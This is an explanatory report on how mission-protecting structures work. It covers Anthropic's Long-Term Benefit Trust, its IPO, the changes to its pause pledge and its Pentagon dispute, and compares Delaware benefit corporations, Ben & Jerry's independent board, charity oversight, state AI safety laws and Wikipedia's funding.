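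### Who can overrule or sue the trustees?

Anthropic's legal advisers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe that protects stockholders. They said the required majority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful, but did not give the percentages.

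*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A writer called loops read the company's certificate of incorporation before the share offering and found no provision for overriding the trust. The certificate also required the trust's consent to abolish its special share. The failsafe for overriding the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Nor had it published a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can appoint. A Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), made a similar complaint four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. It said that the trust had enormous influence, including the power to block important decisions,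 but that investors could not read its terms.

The right to sue the trustees is just as lopsided. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a careless trustee to court. A purpose trust like Anthropic's has no beneficiaries, so someone else has to enforce it, and Anthropic's advisers say that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this arrangement curious. Stockholders would have good reason to sue if the trustees blocked a safe and profitable model out of spite, but if the trustees allowed a dangerous model that made a fortune, everyone with the right to sue would profit from that decision.

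### What the share offering changed

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The buyers got very little say under what Anthropic called "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" in its registration statement.

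Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of the vote through one Class F share, except on the directors the trust chooses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote however much new stock the company issues. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

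The arrangement separates the founders' power from their wealth more thoroughly than Google's or Meta's does. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of it. Doing so would not reduce their control. It would also leave each of them with about $4 billion, so the share price may still matter to them.

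If the failsafe counts votes in the ordinary way, outside investors can no longer use it without the founders, because they hold only 49.9 per cent. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some issues, which fits Mowshowitz's reading that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The danger critics saw, that investors would overrule the trustees, has probably shrunk, but the trust now depends more on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to supervise.

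Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to replace the directors through ordinary elections. The trust's share has no expiry date. While the founders remain, Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which most listed companies must fill with independent directors.

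It remains unclear who can stop Anthropic from selling a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit requirement that the company defer to its board on such a decision. The board has a safety and risk committee, and the trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. Anthropic must also warn the trustees before certain transactions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. But the trustees' main power is to replace directors, which is little use when a release is days away. OpenAI's safety committee has clearer power, since the company's agreement with California lets the committee halt a release.

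### The promise to pause, before and after February 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first safety frameworks, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models but could not yet meet the safeguards for their level. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors were doing, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

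The company widened the exception in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer covered theft by some of its own employees. The company treated this as a minor clarification, but outsiders noticed that the standard had become easier to meet just as it began to apply.

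On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge itself. The new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the most demanding safeguards are now industry recommendations. Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it treats as targets rather than hard commitments. According to Time, the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

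Suppose Anthropic and two rivals have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and none has adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy would require it to stop whatever the others did, while its 2026 policy would require it to stop only if it thought it was in the lead. If all three companies adopted the 2026 policy, at most one would actually be in the lead, and none would have to stop if each believed a rival was slightly ahead.

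Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not have helped anyone if the company had stopped training models while competitors continued. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. It also found that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Without a government's help, one company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the most capable models, such as protection against the best state hackers.

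Supporters of the change add that a company facing a hard limit is tempted to misjudge how close it is. They have a point, because auditors in Gujarat reported a suspicious number of plants just under the legal limit, and a company that must stop work at a threshold it measures itself has a similar reason to interpret the measurements in its own favor.

Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed a draft, welcomed the emphasis on reporting but told Time he was worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The larger problem is that Anthropic's main reason, competition among AI developers, was already well known in 2023, and a promise to pause has value only when pausing would let a competitor get ahead. In Hart and Zingales's terms, Anthropic had moved from refusing to do harm to asking whether a rival would do it anyway. That may be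 the right question, but people who joined, funded or trusted the company because of its earlier position did not get what it had promised them.

The trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors on any of this, because they first held a majority on the board seven weeks after the revision.

### Two exceptions the Pentagon would not accept

Two days after revising its policy, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The refusal put at risk far more than the agreement the two had signed in July 2025, which was worth up to $200 million. Claude was running on the department's classified networks at the time.

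Officials replied that they did not plan to do either, that the law already restricted both, and that a supplier should not tell the armed forces how to operate. The last argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. Amodei answered that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with people's data.

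On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". The government normally reserves that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and the label can prevent military contractors from using a product in their work for the defence department. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

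The lost contract's full value was about 1.2 per cent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's third quarter alone. The label was the greater threat, and Anthropic told the court that it might cost the company billions of dollars in sales that year. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and the publicity helped the Claude app reach the top of Apple's American download chart. But the company did not know this would happen when it refused, so the decision should count as a real risk taken for a stated principle.

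In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), business-law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that Anthropic's structure helps explain the standoff. They say OpenAI now works like a business that earns money for a charity, so it can defend a Pentagon contract as income that will one day pay for medical research. Anthropic, they argue, exists to pursue its mission through the business itself, so it can't use that defense when a contract conflicts with the mission.

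The distinction, which resembles the one between differentiated and integrated hybrids, is useful but explains this dispute poorly. The trust's appointees did not yet have a majority in February, and Amodei, a founder of the company, announced the refusal and would probably have said the same thing under any charter. OpenAI also said that its agreement barred its own models from the two uses forbidden to Claude, so the companies disagreed less about the principle than about whether the department's wording protected it. Anthropic has since moved a little closer to OpenAI's corporate model. Lichtenberg reports that it has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price, and any unpopular decision that lowers the share price now also reduces the fund's value.

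### Six weeks without a training run

Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He wrote that the company accepted outside evaluators but wanted everything else to apply to the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic did slow down a little. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

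Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and nothing in the revised policy obviously required it. OpenAI's two-week pause in August, by contrast, followed from a rule in its own framework. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but nine months later it paused by choice. Anthropic announced the delay ten days after its share offering closed, so the people who bought at $83 could not take it into account. They could not have prevented it anyway, because of the founders' votes.

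The delay will probably make very little difference to the world. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the course of AI development, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, as does everyone else's work. The estimate comes from a model and could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but even ten days would be a short postponement.

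If six weeks of restraint gives the world two or three extra days, then Kaplan was largely right that one developer gains little by stopping alone. The delay is then also better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders are willing to give up than of protection for the public. How much they gave up is hard to say. Releasing a model later delays sales, but it also gives Anthropic time to improve the product, and its business customers place some value on a reputation for care.

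### Does selling the best models buy influence over safety?

Anthropic answers most of these criticisms by arguing that it can do more good at the front of the industry than outside it. It argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, so somebody who takes the dangers seriously should be among the leaders. In its view, selling frontier models pays for safety research on those models, gives competitors a reason to match Anthropic's standards, and makes governments listen.

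The best evidence for this is how quickly other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. OpenAI published its own three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI responded similarly to Amodei's September 2026 call for independent evaluators. A small charity that published the same ideas would probably have waited longer for a response.

But Anthropic was not the only influence on its rivals. The British government had asked the leading developers to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so some of them would have written one anyway. Imitation can also spread weaker commitments. Six months after Anthropic allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival behaved badly, OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework. There is no proof that OpenAI copied either the framework or the exception, but if Anthropic takes credit for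 the framework, it can hardly rule out some blame for the exception. And in the Pentagon dispute, where Anthropic used its position most openly, the government refused to change its stance and a competitor had signed by the end of the day.

This kind of influence also has a drawback, because Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals to maintain it. In 2022 the company finished training the first version of Claude and held it back for safety research, when releasing it could have made Anthropic famous. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. By 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the core of Anthropic's business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Many of the people who worry most about losing control of AI think using AI this way is the most dangerous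 thing a developer could do.

Anthropic's financial commitments add to this pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand. It can pay the rest only if customers keep buying, which they will do only if its models stay competitive.

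Like OpenAI's argument for staying at the cutting edge, this one has no natural limit. It would be easier to believe if Anthropic said in advance what it wanted its influence to achieve and when it would stop if its approach was not working. The old pledge to pause came closer to this than anything that has replaced it.

### Do they all follow the money in the end?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their different structures have affected what they do. Lévesque wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of AI, because a company that must keep raising money will listen to those who can provide it, whatever its charter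 says.

Google's history fits this pattern well. It kept its promise about weapons while such work was a small part of its business and its staff were angry, then dropped the promise once governments had become important customers for AI. DeepMind never got the independence that might have let it refuse. Anthropic's February revision also fits, since the company gave up its most expensive commitment and cited competition as a reason.

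The Pentagon dispute does not fit Lévesque's claim about "any tensions". Anthropic could have kept its contract and avoided a fight with the government by accepting the wording the department offered everyone, and it expected to lose a lot by refusing. The November delay is a weaker counterexample, because nobody knows what it cost. Both decisions may have been investments in Anthropic's reputation. But if a company counts as following the money both when it takes a contract and when it turns one down, no decision could prove the claim wrong. Elsewhere in her introduction, Lévesque writes more cautiously that it is unclear whether any of these companies has the right incentives. The evidence supports that statement better than her stronger claim.

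The record offers even less support for claims about the effect of legal structure. Google gave up Pentagon work in 2018 without any special structure. At Anthropic, the costly decisions seem to have come from the founders, and there is no public case in which the trust made the company do something its managers opposed. The trustees and managers may agree, or the trustees may not have tried to overrule them. OpenAI's directors also looked powerful until November 2023. Fried, a law professor who studies these arrangements, told Fortune (2026) that they have to work for the long term: "You have to look beyond who are the people there now". Anthropic's trust will be tested in this way once five of the seven founders have left.

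## What can benefit corporations, charities and independent boards enforce?

If Anthropic's trustees neglect their purpose, only the company and its larger stockholders can sue them. Other ways of protecting a mission have similar gaps. How well each one works depends on who can sue, what a judge will examine, and how easily the owners can remove it.

| Device | Who holds the power | Who can sue over the mission | What a court reviews | How it ends |
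|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors, usually elected by shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Whether directors were informed and free of conflicts, and the decision was not absurd | The board proposes leaving and a majority of the voting shares agrees |
| Ordinary corporation | Directors and any controlling owners | Shareholders, to protect their investment | Whether directors served shareholders, with much leeway | The owners sell or change their minds |
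| Contractual board | Directors protected by an agreement with the owner | Whoever the contract allows | The wording of the contract | The parties amend it, or the owner breaks it and nobody can sue |
| Charity | Its directors | A fellow director or the attorney general | Loyalty, care and the use of the assets | Officials or a court approve a change |
| State AI safety law | The developer, which writes its own framework | Mainly the attorney general | Whether the developer published a framework and followed it | The developer revises the framework, or legislators repeal the law |

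### The duty to balance in Delaware

People harmed by a public benefit corporation cannot sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant for. Only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance the public benefit with shareholders' financial interests. Those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company, though $2 million of shares is enough if the company is listed on a national stock exchange.

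At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a wealthy critic could afford the right to sue. But a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so critics generally can't buy in afterwards to challenge it. OpenAI is still private, so shareholders would need a 2 per cent stake to sue. That would cost about $11 billion, based on the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares at the end of 2025.

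Shareholders who own enough stock to sue will still find it hard to win. A director meets the duty to balance if the decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict. Delaware companies can also excuse directors from paying damages unless the directors were disloyal or acted in bad faith. If a director had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's charter says it does.

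Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies, first applied these rules to a sale of control in July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. In early 2025 MPower held less than the $17 million in cash that its lenders required. Two of those lenders offered $20 million if they could also turn nearly $109 million of MPower's debt into shares. They would pay $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, and their combined stake would rise from about 25 to 85 per cent.

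A committee of three independent directors approved the deal. Shareholders with more than half of the stock had asked for a vote, but the company never held one. A group with nearly 30 per cent sued and lost before trial.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) held that directors who sell control of a public benefit corporation do not have to seek the best price for shareholders, as directors of an ordinary corporation must, because they have to weigh other interests too. He left open whether a court should ask if their balancing was reasonable. The shareholders complained only that the committee should have looked harder for a better deal. They did not allege that it ignored students or the public, and they did not use their right to request company records, which might have shown whether it did.

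The ruling helps directors who want to sell to a buyer that will look after the mission, even if another bidder offers more. But it also protects directors who give lenders control of the company. MPower's lenders gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new debt, changes to the charter and the hiring of managers. This is a plain case of resource dependence, and the duty to balance did not prevent it. The lenders may be good for students, though, and MPower might have failed without the money.

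### Leaving the form, and how vague the promises are

Shareholders can also vote to give up the duty. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting shares to adopt or give up benefit-corporation status (Delaware Code, *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights*, 2019). The state then dropped both special votes, mainly to encourage more companies to become benefit corporations. The board now proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares approves it, under the ordinary rule for changing a charter. MPower's two lenders, with 85 per cent of the shares and seven directors, could probably do this by themselves. A company can write a higher threshold into its charter, and founders who expect to lose control would be wise to do so.

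Companies also choose the purpose that directors must weigh. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon reviewed the charters of the most economically significant public benefit corporations. They found most of the purposes too vague and aspirational to have much legal effect, or even to reliably check the companies' behaviour.

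If Saltmarsh promised in its charter to "promote coastal resilience", almost anything it did would qualify. A shareholder could check a more specific promise, such as nine hours of free flood warning for every household, against the company's records. Directors would still only have to weigh that promise against the shareholders' interests, but they could hardly claim to have made an informed decision if they had never looked at how much warning households received.

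Benefit corporations do not always report on their progress. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the companies he checked had complied with the reporting rules in several states that required public reports. Delaware requires a report only every two years, lets the directors choose the standards, and does not make the company show it to anyone but shareholders.

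Benefit corporation status does not seem to deter investors. For *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Davidoff Solomon studied nearly 300 benefit corporations that had raised private investment, and found ordinary venture capital funds among the backers. These investors may have thought a public purpose would be good for business, or that it would cost them nothing. There is much less evidence about what happens to such companies over ten or twenty years, partly because Delaware created the form only in 2013. xAI gave up its status within about a year of its founding without announcing it, so a count based on company announcements would miss some departures.

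### Etsy's certificate

People often confuse public benefit corporations with B Corps. A B Corp is a company certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit that assesses how businesses treat workers, customers and the environment. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was an ordinary Delaware corporation when it earned the certification in 2012 and still was when it sold shares to the public in 2015.

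B Lab required the companies it certified to become benefit corporations as well if their state offered that legal form, and Etsy's deadline fell in 2017. That year, under pressure from an activist investor, Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut about a fifth of its staff. In November it announced that it would not convert and would give up its B Corp certification. The new chief executive, Josh Silverman, called conversion complicated and untested for a listed company. His objection was fair, since holders of two-thirds of the voting shares would have had to approve the change.

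Losing the certificate did not change the legal duties of Etsy's directors. The episode is therefore weak evidence about benefit corporations, though it suggests that Etsy's new managers had little desire to bind themselves. Certification can require more than Delaware law does, because B Lab scores what a company does. But a company that no longer wants to meet the standard can stop applying, and customers can do little except shop elsewhere.

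### What craigslist's founders were not allowed to do

Craigslist tried to protect a public purpose inside an ordinary corporation. It published most classified ads free and charged only for a few kinds, such as job ads in some cities. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, together owned most of the shares. eBay bought 28.4 per cent of the company in 2004 and launched a competing site in the United States in 2007.

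On 1 January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board to adopt three defences. They staggered the directors' elections so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own. They adopted a poison pill that made it hard for eBay to buy more shares or to sell its stake in one piece. They also offered shareholders one new share for every five they held if they agreed to give craigslist the first chance to buy their stock when they sold. Both men accepted and eBay refused, so eBay's stake fell to 24.9 per cent.

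Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster said the poison pill would protect craigslist's culture of community service from eBay after their deaths. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery cancelled the pill and the share offer but let the staggered elections stand. Chancellor William Chandler wrote that the directors had chosen a for-profit corporation and had to accept its duties. They could not use a pill to defend a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's value for its stockholders. Cook still quotes the case for the standard that applies to directors of an ordinary corporation.

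The ruling is narrower than often assumed. eBay had not asked the court to make craigslist charge for more advertisements, and Chandler didn't order it to. Newmark and Buckmaster held most of the votes, so they could go on running a mostly free site, and they did. eBay sold its shares back to craigslist in 2015. The business judgment rule would also favor directors who say that free advertisements attract users and will eventually pay off. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they had used the company's powers against another shareholder and admitted that their aim was not to increase shareholder value.

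An ordinary corporation can serve the public for as long as its controlling owners want it to, but those owners will find it much harder to bind their successors. Delaware's benefit corporation law, passed in 2013, would have let craigslist's directors openly cite the community as a reason for their decisions, but eBay could still have argued that the directors had a conflict of interest.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

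The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's used a contract to bind its future owner. Unilever announced in April 2000 that it would buy the company for $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The merger agreement, which was later filed in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), set up a board with 11 seats. One seat went to the chief executive and one to Unilever's appointee. Seven went to independent "Class I" directors, who would choose their own successors, and two to "Class M" directors named by an outside company. Unilever could remove any of these nine only if most of the directors in the same class asked it to.

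The Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing ingredients, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if it reasonably thought this would damage the essential character of the brand. Unilever made the final decision on the yearly business plan and on who was chief executive. The company also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, adjusted for inflation and sales. After ten years, those payments could stop if Unilever reasonably found the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation unacceptable.

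This seems to have worked for about two decades. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the board kept a Vermont factory open and resisted cheaper ingredients. The memorandum is one side's argument in a lawsuit, but it also quotes Unilever's former chief counsel, who said of the board's permanence, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

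Unilever's relationship with Ben & Jerry's broke down after the ice cream maker decided in 2021 to stop selling its products in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever arranged to sell the brand's rights there to an Israeli businessman, and Ben & Jerry's board sued, as Fortune (2022) reported. They settled in December 2022, and Unilever promised to respect the board's authority. The directors sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and Donald Trump, and later of forcing out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. It also argued that the social mission had to be nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

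In 2025 Unilever split off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum set a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors and counted the years they had already served, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum says its changes follow the merger agreement.

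On 21 August, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He accepted that the board's authority was in tension with the limits on its power to sue. But he wrote that the agreement listed all of the Class I directors' powers, and that these "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). He did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026).

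The founders' side had apparently thought about enforcement. Food Online (2000) reported at the time of the sale that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense. These were probably the two Class M directors. If so, the agreement gave one group most of the board seats and a different group the right to sue. The larger group found out 26 years later that it could not enforce most of its own powers.

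Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the foundation. The directors have experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), co-founder Ben Cohen said that the company had added them improperly and was undermining the mission's independence. The company replied that it was restoring the governance the agreement required. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reported that the old foundation had already warned it might not survive without its funding, though Magnum said it remained committed to paying.

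As a global company, Magnum has understandable reasons for not wanting a subsidiary to take sides on Gaza. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that in September Magnum called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. If the accusations are true, Magnum had a reason to want her removed, but they don't explain why it needed a rule that also removed two other directors.

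According to the Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026), corporate lawyers are asking whether the structure was ever designed to last. Its weakest points look fixable. A similar contract could let every protected director sue at the owner's expense, forbid new eligibility rules without the directors' consent, and put several years of the foundation's money in a separate account. But a buyer would probably pay less for a company on those terms, or not buy it at all.

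### Attorneys general and charities

Usually only a fellow director or the attorney general can sue a charity's directors, because a charity may be meant to benefit the entire public, and if everyone could sue, it might spend its donations on lawyers. Donors usually can't sue either, unless they reserved the right when they gave. Directors seldom sue their colleagues, so enforcement depends largely on whether the attorney general is interested. An attorney general has many other duties and must answer to voters who may never have heard of the charity.

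Officials have the most leverage when a charity wants to move its business into a for-profit company. Charitable assets must stay in charitable use, so the charity has to receive fair value for what it gives up. An official who objects can delay the deal for months or years while investors wait, so both sides usually prefer to negotiate.

In the early 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and at first offered charity nothing in return. After consumer groups and state officials objected, it proposed giving about $100 million over time. By 1996 the officials had secured roughly $3 billion for two new health foundations. The law on charitable assets had not changed, so the increase came mostly from the officials' willingness to reject lower offers.

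Officials can bargain over a price more easily than over control. Accountants can estimate what an insurer is worth, and a foundation can spend that money on health care, but the power to stop a dangerous AI model has no such price. This is partly why the attorneys general of California and Delaware asked OpenAI for continued nonprofit control and a safety committee as well as shares. Once such a deal closes, officials can no longer threaten to block it. They can still enforce its written conditions, but future enforcement will depend on whether their successors are willing to act.

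### State laws on safety frameworks

Lawmakers can also make a company's own promises enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main rules to developers that build the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

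New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires companies to publish frameworks, but they must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and higher for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, leaving a law mainly about disclosure.

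In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers. The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

A company can still weaken a framework after publishing it. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft, but lets the company decide how strict to be. The developer must legally keep the promises in its published framework until it changes them.

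The risk of a fine for missing its own goals gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026 it could therefore drop the pledge to pause without changing the framework it had written for the state. Keeping the two apart may be sensible, because companies might then keep setting ambitious goals. But readers of a safety policy need to check which parts a state can enforce.

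Vague wording can make even the binding parts of a safety framework hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it had followed the framework and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The public cannot sue over such a dispute under SB 53, so the attorney general would have to decide whether to pursue it.

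Audits should make it harder for companies to break their promises unnoticed. The results from Gujarat suggest that how well audits work will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats their work. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, the developer could pass by weakening the framework first, though it would have to do so in public.

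## Which organisations have kept their purpose while earning money?

A law or a contract can only slow down managers who want to drop a promise. Some organisations have kept their promises while earning money for decades, and Wikipedia is probably the best known. Volunteers write it, and it has never carried paid advertising despite being one of the most visited websites in the world.

### Wikipedia's writers can leave with the encyclopedia

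Wikipedia could easily have become an advertising business, since Bomis, the company that launched it in 2001, sold advertisements on its other sites. In early 2002 Larry Sanger, who ran the project from day to day, mentioned that Wikipedia might carry them too. Many of the Spanish edition's editors left in protest and set up a rival at the University of Seville. They were able to take the articles with them because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse the text. Wikipedia never ran the advertisements, and in 2003 Bomis's co-founder Jimmy Wales handed the project to a new charity, the Wikimedia Foundation.

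Resource dependence protects Wikimedia's mission because the resource it needs most is unpaid writing. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to June 2025 lists 394 employees and roughly 265,000 volunteers. If those volunteers left, they could copy every article to another site, whereas people who leave Facebook can't move their friends to another network.

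Donors supplied $187.6 million of that year's $205.4 million in revenue, or 91 per cent. Most of them are readers who give small sums when they see a banner, so they use what they pay for, and the foundation doesn't depend much on any one of them. Its board handbook requires it to refuse larger gifts that might constrain its decisions (Wikimedia Foundation).

A charity that depends on donation appeals is tempted to exaggerate its need. International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) describes British readers asking why a charity with that much in assets was warning them about hardware costs. The Wikimedia Foundation's tax filing showed net assets of $296.6 million, enough for about 19 months of spending. That is a sensible reserve for an organisation that cannot sell shares in a bad year, but it doesn't indicate a financial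 emergency. In late 2022, volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia objected that planned fundraising banners would mislead readers about the site's finances, and the foundation rewrote them.

Volunteers also complain about where the money goes. An article in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, called on the foundation to spend at least a quarter of its revenue on supporting the community, and remarked that "he who has the gold makes the rules". By its own accounting, the foundation already meets that target, with $60.4 million, or 29 per cent of revenue, spent on "support for volunteers". But that category includes lawyers, lobbying and communications, and only $29 million of it was paid in grants.

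### Wikimedia's new customers

The foundation's sources of income have started to change. Wikimedia Enterprise, its data service, charges companies that want Wikipedia's content faster and in larger volumes than the free service allows. The articles stay free. The service had only 13 commercial customers in 2024–25, but its revenue rose by 148 per cent to $8.3 million, about 4 per cent of the foundation's total. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners.

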